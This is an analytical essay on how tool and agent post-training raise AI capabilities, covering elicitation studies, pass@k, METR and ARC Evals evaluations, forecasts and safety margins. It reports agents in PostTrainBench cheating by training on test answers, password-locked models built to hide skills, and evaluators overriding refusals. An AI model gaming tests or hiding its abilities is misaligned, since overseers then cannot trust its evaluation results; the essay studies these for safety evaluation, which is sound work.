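Zeng and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show the effects of both model size and training on agent trajectories. Adding the trajectories to ordinary conversations in the training data raised the score on their index for unfamiliar tasks by 0.03 in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.42 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 0.34 higher than the smaller one without the trajectories and 0.73 higher with them.

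### The results nobody has published

The table has two empty cells for leading commercial models. One is for a current model that has had all its training except practice with tools, and the other is for GPT-4's base model given the tool training of 2026. METR's score for GPT-4's base model fills neither cell, because that model had no post-training.

Only the developers could produce these results. They would have to repeat much of a model's post-training without the tool data, and they would have little reason to sell the resulting model. Competitors might also learn from the comparison which parts of the training are worth copying. Even outside evaluators can publish only part of what they learn. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR summarised some of the company's assurances instead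 of giving them in full.

One of those assurances seems to support scale as the explanation. OpenAI told METR that the abilities METR had measured were consistent with trends in "effective training compute". METR did not independently verify this. Effective compute usually counts more efficient training methods as if they were extra hardware, and practice with tools also uses training compute. The statement could therefore be true even if tool training caused much of the improvement.

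*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of yearly growth in overall AI capability. It attributes 0.30 units on a capability index to software and 0.27 to computing power, so software's share is about 52%. Better reasoning and tool training would presumably both count as software, so the breakdown doesn't separate their effects.

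## Is skill with tools a capability, or a way of showing one?

METR found a large gain from GPT-4's post-training, but its comparison doesn't show whether the extra training gave the model new abilities or let it use ones it already had. Training on tools could add ability, as people tend to think increasing a model's size does, or reveal it, as they tend to think a better interface does.

The answer matters for safety because anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can cheaply bring out a skill the model already has, but would have to spend heavily to build one that takes months of training.

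### Two views

On the latent-skill view, a model learns most of what an agent needs during pretraining, because web text is full of shell commands, error messages and programming documentation. Training on tools then only teaches the model to use this knowledge in the right format at the right moment.

The new-skill view holds that planning a long task, checking the work and recovering from a failed step are separate abilities, which documents seldom show. A tutorial, for example, gives the command that worked and omits the failed attempts. A model would have to learn these abilities by acting and seeing what happens, or by imitating an agent that already has them.

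*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French dictionary.

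This definition leaves out skills that no prompt reveals but a little fine-tuning does, and tool use may be one of them. Testing the latent-skill view therefore requires looking at training as well as prompting. If the view is right, a small amount of training data should be enough to bring the skill out. The model should also succeed occasionally before training, so the skill should show up over many attempts. Finally, the skill should carry over to interfaces that were not used in training.

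### How little training is enough?

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid a skill in models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations also worked on code, but it struggled on maths when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

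These experiments show that a hidden skill usually takes little training to bring out when good demonstrations exist. They don't show that every skill that takes little training was already there, since a model could also learn something easy from scratch. Needing a lot of training is therefore better evidence against the latent-skill view than needing little is for it. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to do the task well before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to bring out than a skill that was hidden naturally. They say that eliciting skills by fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model could gain from tools, scaffolds or very large training runs.

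Function calling provides a more direct test. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did the post-training. Each agent had ten hours and one high-end processor to train a small base model for one target test. The function-calling test requires a single call with exactly the right arguments. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score of four base models on this test from 1.5% to 75.9%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the average rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%.

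*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on the same tests for a newer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below gives the share of the gap that the agent closed between the base models and the versions their developers post-trained.

| Test | Base models | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by their developers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 111% |
| Writing short Python functions | 12.8% | 64.0% | 71.5% | 87% |
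| School mathematics | 20.4% | 69.5% | 87.0% | 74% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 26.4% | 70.2% | 36% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 7.5% | 29.2% | 21% |

The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because it trained each model for one test while the developers wanted models that do many things. Even so, a day's work by the agent gave the models all of the function-calling skill that the developers' training did, and about a fifth of the skill at competition mathematics. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge. On the GPQA science questions, the base models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

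Function calling is harder to classify because worked examples in the prompt barely improved it. They more than doubled the base models' scores on school mathematics and Python, but raised function calling only from 1.5% to 1.7%. By the definition above, the base models lacked the skill unless a better prompt would have revealed it. Yet they acquired it within hours. Either the skill was latent and only training could bring it out, or it is so simple that the distinction hardly matters.

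Some of the agents also cheated by training on the test's answers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did this with the function-calling test for three of the four base models, because the public copy of the test labels its evaluation questions as training data. An automated judge replaced the scores of the runs it caught with the base model's score, though it may have missed others. Results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6's function-calling score. Neither the cheating nor the variation is likely to explain a rise from 1.5% to over 90%. However, making a single correct call is a very small part of what an agent does.

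Desktop work took more data, but less than one might expect. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to combine mouse and keyboard actions with code. Before this training, with both kinds of action available, the model completed 46.5% of OSWorld-Verified. Training it to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 800 practice tasks raised this to 58.8%, and a much larger set of recordings, collected from about 5,400 tasks, raised it to 62.75%. The 800 tasks therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain. Qwen3.5-27B could already operate a desktop moderately well, so the result shows how little data such a model needs to improve, but is weak evidence about what it took to reach that starting level.

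### What can the untrained model do in many attempts?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will look incapable in an ordinary test. Researchers detect such rare successes with pass@k, the fraction of problems in a test that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy result, so evaluators usually run a larger number, $n$. If $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate for that problem is

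$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to draw three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120 \approx 53\%$.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. It tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the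 problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model that makes enough attempts will sometimes get the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems by hand. On one test, the original model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. They also found that the original model gave a high probability to the answers its trained version produced, as expected if training only selected among answers the original could already produce.

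A model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did better at every value of $k$ than it had before that training. By this measure, a model can learn something new by imitation even where reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable at what it can already do.

None of these problems required a long series of actions in an outside environment, which Yue and colleagues suggest as one possible reason that reinforcement learning produced nothing new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this on agents that search for information in a ReAct loop. Its measure, pass@(k,T), varies both the number of attempts, $k$, and the depth of interaction allowed in each, $T$. Reinforcement learning did widen the set of solvable problems when the agent had to combine several uses of the tool. The improvement came mostly from better reasoning about the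 search results, not from better searching.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) used the same kind of measure and also found that training can extend what the original model solves. It attributes the gains mainly to the trained agents getting better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. Their individual actions weren't consistently better. With a tighter limit on interaction, their advantage shrank and could reverse, which makes sense if the training mostly taught them to use long attempts.

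Evidence from desktop agents supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. When Yang and colleagues added reinforcement learning after imitation, pass@1 on OSWorld-Verified rose from 62.75% to 66.44%, and pass@3 rose from 70.88% to 76.44%. The pass@3 gain is about 20 of the 361 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.0 points. The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 grew from 8.1 to 10.0 points, whereas it would have shrunk if training had only made the agent more consistent on tasks it already solved in some attempts.

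But three attempts are far fewer than the tens or hundreds at which the original models overtook the trained ones in mathematics. Suppose training raises a model's chance of success on a task from 1% to 30%. The model's pass@3 rises from about 3% to 66%, so the task looks newly solvable although the original model could already solve it occasionally. Golubev and colleagues' result for their coding agent has the same limitation, because ten attempts don't show what the original model would have solved in 500.

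The desktop agent had learned by imitating Claude before its reinforcement learning began, so its pass@3 result doesn't show what the original Qwen model could do. Without that imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the score by only 1.7 points, from 46.5% to 48.2%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, found nearly the opposite with a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It scored 54.5% on OSWorld-Verified before their training and about 53% after imitating 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reinforcement learning on about 10,900 tasks then raised the score to 62.1%. The two projects used different data and methods, and together they show that neither imitation nor reinforcement learning accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

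For long tasks, the dispute is partly about what to count. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and training raises the agent's reliability at each step from 80% to 95%:

$$0.80^{50} \approx 0.0014\%, \qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%.$$

Before training, the agent would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would have only a 0.4% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. After training, it would succeed about once in 13. The training only made the agent more reliable at individual steps it already usually got right, but measured on the whole task, it created an ability that no practical number of attempts would have revealed before.

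### Does the skill carry over?

If training on one interface improves an agent only in that interface, the agent has learned habits specific to it. A gain that carries over to other interfaces could come from a new skill or from one the agent already had, so we can't tell which view is right from transfer alone. Testing for transfer does show how much of an improvement is general.

Yang and colleagues trained their agent on Linux desktops and then tested it on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks, with no Windows training data:

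| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | OSWorld-Verified (Linux) | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, screen only | 46.6% | 40.8% |
| Before training, screen and code | 46.5% | 56.4% |
| After imitation, screen and code | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, screen and code | 66.4% | 63.9% |

The highlighted 23-point gain on Windows compares the fully trained agent with an untrained one that couldn't run code. Letting the untrained agent run code accounts for 15.6 of those points. When both agents could take the same actions, training added 7.5 points on Windows and 19.9 on Linux.

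Most of the loss was in the imitation stage, which added 16.3 points on Linux but only 1.5 on Windows. Reinforcement learning added 3.7 points on Linux and 5.9 on Windows. In the failed Windows attempts, the agent often chose a sound strategy but then wrote commands in the style of Bash, the Linux command line, even though its prompt allowed only Python. It seems to have learned both general strategy and Linux-specific habits from Claude's recordings, which may explain why imitation helped less on Windows.

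The imitation gain depended little on recordings of the programs being tested, though. When Yang and colleagues removed every recording from the nine application domains that OSWorld covers, nearly half of the desktop data, the score after imitation fell only from 62.75% to 62.31%.

Wang and colleagues tested transfer to websites by training models in environments that included 94 imitation web applications, none of them copies of the WebArena sites. A smaller model gained 7.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 3.7 on WebArena, while a larger one, with 397 billion parameters, gained 10.4 and 2.0. They fairly present this as evidence that the skills generalise, but half to four-fifths of the improvement didn't carry over to WebArena. They did each of their largest training runs only once, so the 2-point gain could be partly chance.

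Their agent also learned to group actions into a single turn, which they hadn't designed the training to teach. It started with about one action per turn and ended with between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened its attempts by 33% to 45%. It grouped predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, and rarely included one whose result it needed to see before continuing. The turn limit probably encouraged this, because an agent that ran out of turns received less reward. This judgement about when to look at the screen is useful, but it wouldn't help in a scaffold that accepts only one action at a time.

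A trained model can also lose some of its skill when the scaffold changes. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes what happens to a coding model after reinforcement learning in a single harness. The model makes more formatting errors when the tool format changes, behaves worse when the harness arranges the history differently, and fails to plan for itself if it had relied on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop. The report's remedy is to train in several harnesses at once.

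*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) separates what stays in the model from what depends on the harness. During training, one teacher model wrote advice on how to repair particular kinds of bug, while another kept improving the agent's tools and the automatic routines around them. The agent had learned the repair strategies and kept its gains when the researchers removed the advice, but its score fell by up to 7.7 points when they removed the improved tools and routines.

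*Harness-S* (2026) also reports partial transfer. A 4-billion-parameter model kept its lead over models trained by other methods in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in the harness it had trained in.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two coding models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that the harness affected token use more than success. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a modest loss of skill, but a model that needs many more tokens in one harness than in another will fail there if the token limit is low.

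### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for handling this question in practice. Evaluators sort an agent's failures into three kinds and treat each differently.

A spurious failure has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability. A little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly every task. Evaluators should repair these failures, or even count the affected runs as successes. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures during development but count any that remain in the final test against the model. A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix for any one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of budget. Evaluators can repair tradeoffs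 as they would spurious failures, or try to reduce them during development and accept those that remain.

The guidelines settle some of the cases from 2023 and leave others open:

| Failure in 2023 | Kind of failure under METR's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Giving up after a badly formatted command | Spurious |
| Describing the steps of a phishing attack without taking them | Spurious |
| Inventing employees' email addresses | Spurious if it is one specific bad habit; a tradeoff if the agent generally guesses when it should look things up |
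| Repeating an action that has failed | Spurious as a repetitive habit; a tradeoff as too much persistence with a poor approach |
| Clicking the wrong element on a website | A tradeoff if the browser displayed the page badly; real if the model misread it |

METR offers further checks for failures that come from a model's habits. A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. Loops meet both conditions. But the fix must also work in every situation, and an agent trained to abandon an approach sooner may give up on a server that only needed another minute to start.

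Which failures count as real also depends on when the model is evaluated. A model that can't click accurately has a real limitation as long as nobody knows an easy way to train it to do so. Once developers have the data and a method, the same mistake in the same model becomes easy to correct. The categories therefore describe what evaluators can currently fix and don't establish which capabilities the model already had. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and says it hasn't confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural ones.

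### Format, grounding and persistence

The answer depends on the skill. Writing a call in the correct format is close to a way of showing ability, because small base models learn it in hours and the knowledge needed to fill in the arguments comes from elsewhere. It is also the skill most easily tied to one harness, so a model that makes formatting errors in an unfamiliar harness may still be able to do the task.

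Grounding looks more like a new skill, though a narrow one. GPT-4o found the right spot on the screen far more often with a separate grounding model than by itself, so it could often choose the right button but not locate it. It did hit some targets unaided, which random clicking would rarely do, so it already had some of the skill. But UI-TARS learned to read screens and point from tens of billions of tokens of interface data, which is hard to describe as only bringing out an existing ability. Once a model can point accurately, it can apply its existing text-based planning ability to tasks on a screen.

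The case for new capability is strongest for persistence, the ability to keep a long task on course and recover when a step fails. The original models may take individual steps nearly as well as the trained ones, but an agent that can't recover will almost never finish a long task, however many times it tries. Much of this skill seems general, since the Linux-trained agent gained more from reinforcement learning on Windows than on Linux.

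Training can teach an agent to persist without teaching it when to stop. Yang and colleagues generated practice tasks that could all be completed. In each of their two desktop tests, however, about a tenth of the tasks are impossible, and the agent is required to report this. Their agent often kept working on the impossible tasks until it ran out of steps.

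## Could evaluators in 2023 have foreseen the gains?

An evaluator in 2023 could have known that agents would improve without knowing how much or when. ARC Evals expected better agents and said so in print. It was less able to judge the size of the improvement because it couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, and nobody could reliably forecast the timing.

### What ARC Evals expected

ARC Evals wrote in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that its results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a particular model, because someone could build a better agent from it. They could fine-tune the model on replication tasks, or for another purpose that happened to help, such as making it a useful assistant. They could also write better prompts and scaffolds, or build tools and plug-ins that made websites and services easier for the model to use.

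The team was most definite about fine-tuning, which it expected could turn existing models into "substantially more competent agents". In a footnote, it added that the versions of GPT-4 that supported OpenAI's plug-ins, which its agents didn't use, might make more capable agents. Native tool-use training combines fine-tuning with tool support.

The team also said that its tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which might use 100 times as much effective compute, unless somebody tested those models during pretraining. Months earlier, in a post that METR dates to 17 March 2023, Barnes had written that current systems weren't capable enough to pose very large risks, but that "this situation could change quickly".

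The team acted on this expectation in its first tests of GPT-4. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with Asterisk magazine, Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as the browser. The model wrote commands to click on something or describe a page, and the person carried them out. Barnes didn't think this affected the conclusions much, because the team was fairly confident that browsing was "around the corner". By the time of the interview, plug-ins had made it available.

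She had also noticed that GPT-4 could not put all of its knowledge to use. Its plan for a phishing campaign was detailed but read like a blog post explaining phishing to potential victims. It also took the steps in the wrong order, working on the email before building the fake website. A gap like this suggests that practice at carrying out tasks might help, but it doesn't indicate how much.

### The access ARC Evals had

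ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before its release and again for the August 2023 report, under different conditions.

| | Before GPT-4's release | August 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several early versions of GPT-4 | One early version of GPT-4, the version released in March, and Claude v1.3 |
| Fine-tuning by ARC Evals | None | None |
| Web access | A person carried out the model's commands | A text browser |
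| Human help | Sometimes chose among proposed actions or corrected certain mistakes | Overrode refusals and worked around faulty tools |

In the earlier tests, evaluators came closer to asking what a better agent might do. For the August report, the team deliberately built agents about as good as those already available to the public, so the 9 successes in 48 runs reflect what agents could do at the time.

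OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, says that ARC Evals didn't have the final version, which was better at solving problems in some cases. According to OpenAI, ARC Evals still had to test that version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge whether the released model had these risky abilities. By August, ARC Evals had tested the released version but still hadn't fine-tuned it.

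METR later described other limits on this work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, and the team had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. The results were not formally expected to affect whether a model was released. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

### Tests the team could have run

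ARC Evals could have run some informative tests without special access. OpenAI released function calling seven weeks before ARC Evals published its report, so the team could have rerun a few tasks with it. The results would probably have been unimpressive, since the programmer who reproduced the tests later that year gave the agent function calling and a real browser, and it completed only one task that all of ARC Evals' agents had failed.

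Repeating each task would have told the team more. If an agent fails all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Each of ARC Evals' agents tried each task once, and one failed attempt is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. Ten failures lower that limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to about 10%. But 30 attempts at each of the 12 tasks would have required 360 human-supervised runs per agent, and the team would have had to raise the temperature above 0 to make the attempts differ.

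The team could have studied fine-tuning on a smaller, open model. *WebGPT* had shown in 2021 that a model could learn to use a browser from recordings, and by October 2023 *AgentTuning* and *FireAct* had done similar work with Llama 2. But in *AgentTuning*, training on agent recordings hardly helped the small models with unfamiliar tasks, so a team with the resources to test only models of that size might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had little to gain.

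In its first tests, ARC Evals corrected some of the agent's mistakes by hand instead of fine-tuning the model. Barnes said the team picked mistakes it thought fine-tuning could remove, such as hallucinations, to see whether the agent would succeed without them. By June 2023, the team hadn't found ways to improve the models much on the tasks it cared about.

Correcting an agent's mistakes one kind at a time can hide the large gain from correcting them all. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent has a 2% chance of making each of three independent mistakes, any of which ruins the task. Its chance of success is $0.98^{150} \approx 5\%$. Removing one kind of mistake raises this to $0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$, and removing two raises it to $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$. An evaluator with a handful of runs could easily miss the rise from 5% to 13%, even though training that fixed all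 three kinds would make the agent reliable.

The team couldn't run the more decisive tests, which would have meant training GPT-4 on successful attempts or giving it practice with reinforcement learning. Barnes hoped auditors would eventually start from the base model and have a fixed budget for improving it and adding tools, so that the evaluation would cover the improved version.

### How large a gain would have looked likely?

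*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to compare very different kinds of improvements made after a model's initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, better fine-tuning data, and methods of choosing among several answers. The paper appeared in December 2023, four months after ARC Evals' report, but many of the published results it relied on were already available when that report came out.

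The common unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ on a test, and the same model scores $p^*$ after the improvement. If an unimproved model would need compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means the improvement helped as much on this test as training the model with five times the compute. The researchers usually couldn't find a larger model with exactly the same score, so they looked for a small improved model that beat a large unimproved one. This comparison gives a minimum value for the gain.

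Schick and colleagues' tool-using model, Toolformer, is a good example. Its underlying model, GPT-J, took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations to train, while GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so on those tests

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 21.$$

The fine-tuning itself took little compute. It ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters, so the total is about $9.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. That is 0.06% of the original training compute, which the paper rounds to 0.1%.

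Toolformer's gain depended heavily on the test. On question answering, it beat a different large model, OPT, which implies a gain equivalent to more than a sevenfold increase in training compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool. Across the survey, most improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

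An evaluator in 2023 could have inferred from these figures a gain of about one model generation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold gain is 0.7 of that tenfold step, and a twentyfold gain is 1.3 of it. METR's later result for GPT-4 was surprisingly close, with OpenAI's post-training raising the agent's score by about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

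Evaluators could also have seen from the costs that compute wasn't the main obstacle to testing GPT-4. The survey estimates that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning would have cost $500,000 at 1% of that, and only $5,000 at the 0.01% estimated for WebGPT. These figures leave out the cost of paying people to write demonstrations and run the tests, but they are small for a company about to release the model.

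The method has serious limits, some of which are worst for agents. A language model with no way to run commands can't make a phone call however much compute is used to train it. In that case $C'$ doesn't exist, so Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent scaffolds. A very high figure can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on a particular test, not that the improvement is valuable. Extrapolating from a few results on one mathematics test gave a gain of 1.2 million, which the researchers considered implausible.

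The comparisons are also imperfect. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so differences in design or training data may account for part of the gap. Researchers also tend to publish tests on which their method does well. The gains from several improvements probably don't multiply, so an evaluator couldn't combine a 20-fold gain from a tool with a 10-fold gain from a scaffold and expect a 200-fold gain.

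Even a good estimate of the gains for one generation of models would have been too low for the later gains. METR's time-horizon estimates grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, somewhat more than the 135-fold growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Larger models and training in reasoning also contributed to the later growth, so it doesn't refute the survey's figures. An evaluator would have had to forecast all of these factors and how much each increased the effect of the others. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that larger models often benefit more from such improvements, and correctly predicted that models would learn to use more tools and get more practice with them.

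### METR's doubts in March 2024

After its experiments with GPT-4, METR tentatively concluded that a competently fine-tuned model isn't easy to improve dramatically. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so an outsider who tried to improve the agent could easily have made it worse.

The conclusion has held up fairly well for scaffolds. In 2026, METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own plain scaffolds. One exception is the 29-point gain from better elicitation that Starace cites for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. That model was newer than GPT-4 and presumably trained at least as competently.

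Further training turned out to improve agents substantially. The Computer-Using Agent, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scored over seven times as high on OSWorld as GPT-4o had when working from screenshots. The newer agent was allowed more steps, and OpenAI hasn't said how much else it changed, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a rise. In coding, Golubev and colleagues used further training to more than triple the score of an open model that had already been post-trained.

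METR wrote, "We expect substantial headroom to remain", and suggested that there might be more room for easy gains in skills further from those OpenAI had already worked on. Operating a computer through its screen was one such skill. METR also warned that full access to the weights might give much better results.

METR's conclusion was about what is easy, and the later gains weren't easy. Golubev and colleagues needed tens of thousands of attempts for their first stage of training alone. METR was therefore roughly right about what a small outside team could do with a commercial model in a few months, but its result would have been a badly wrong forecast of what developers would achieve.

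### Forecasts with dates

OpenAI had shown that it could predict some abilities before training a model. It forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, using the relationship

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is training compute, the average is over problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the smaller models. This requires smaller models that sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. ARC Evals' agents failed most of their tasks outright, so the team had no curve to extend.

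The forecasts below come from evaluators and give at least a rough date.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models would soon be able to browse the web (Barnes) | Before GPT-4's release | Correct by June 2023 |
| Abilities might be very different in a year, even if developers did nothing more (Barnes) | June 2023 | METR had improved GPT-4 agents by only 8 points by March 2024 |
| Time horizons would double about every seven months, or every four on the recent trend (METR) | March 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two in November 2025 |
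| The horizon of OpenAI's models would be at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, unless the trend broke (METR) | November 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026 |

Barnes's forecast about browsing was the easiest to make, because she knew that others were building browsers for models. Her remark about the following year warned of what might happen, so a small improvement doesn't make it wrong. She was talking about better scaffolds, tools and elicitation for models that already existed, and METR's own work suggests these took longer to produce gains than she feared.

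GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a weak test of the two trends. METR's 95% interval for its time horizon is wide enough to include both predictions.

METR intended 13 hours 25 minutes as a worst case. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of possible growth rates and starting points, projected each one forward, and took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similar models internally before releasing this one.

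The forecast covers only OpenAI, so a result from Anthropic can't strictly prove it wrong, and METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 on a newer set of tasks. Still, Opus 4.6 came within about 10% of the supposed worst case two months early, and in May METR's measurement of an early Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks. The projection probably gave too little weight to the chance that growth would speed up. METR had said that it excluded sudden breaks in the trend and had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

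An evaluator in 2023 would have had even less data to work with. Nobody had yet timed people on a large set of tasks and run old and new models on the same ones, and METR published such measurements only in 2025. Extending the trend in those measurements from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have given a very useful forecast of progress up to o3, though not of the faster growth that followed.

Forecasters also have to say how much effort the testers will put into elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. Pimpale and colleagues, who reported both results, therefore forecast agents' abilities separately for low and high elicitation.

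### Safety margins

An evaluator who can't predict the next improvement can still allow for it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best improvements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and starting protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. They call the gap between the two levels a safety buffer.

According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. ARC Evals' 12 tasks can illustrate the rule, though Anthropic didn't write it for them. Between them, the agents completed four tasks, so they would have been two short of the threshold. But one run per task isn't enough to apply the rule, because an agent with a 10% success rate would usually fail its only attempt. Evaluators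 would need 29 attempts at a task for a 95% chance of seeing that agent succeed at least once.

METR's model of time horizons gives a rough idea of how much room such a rule leaves. With $\beta \approx 0.6$, METR's average for software tasks, the number of times that task length must double for an agent's success rate to fall from 50% to 10% is

$$\frac{\ln(0.5/0.5) - \ln(0.1/0.9)}{0.6} = \frac{\ln 9}{0.6} \approx 3.7.$$

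Agents' success rate on a task would therefore reach 10% about 3.7 doublings of the time horizon before it reached 50%. That is about 26 months of warning if horizons double every seven months, but only 15 if they double every four. The time horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or about 7.5 doublings, so a margin of 3.7 doublings would have covered about half of that growth. The margin would have been adequate only if evaluators had kept testing new models and improved versions of old ones.

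Nobody has found a good way to choose the size of the margin. In a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' figures into a trend over time. The trend matters most for stolen or openly released models, because people can keep adding improvements to them for years. Eli and Joel got only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data was insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well different improvements combine, and experiments that directly test dangerous abilities.

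In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators how to justify a margin. They should first give the model at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. They should then improve it on one set of tasks and test it on another, to avoid tuning the agent to the test. Finally, they should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough.

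Others can check these declarations later. A second team can try to beat the first team's score, and evaluators can compare the projected abilities with those of future agents. METR also suggests running the procedure on a known model, or on one that researchers have trained to hide a skill, to see whether it detects the abilities it should. In 2023, Barnes had proposed a penalty for failing such a check. Developers would forecast how capable their models could become with improvements, and those that guessed too low might have to undergo evaluations more often.

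### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 included several checks that ARC Evals didn't have in 2023. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR couldn't verify these statements and assumed they were true.

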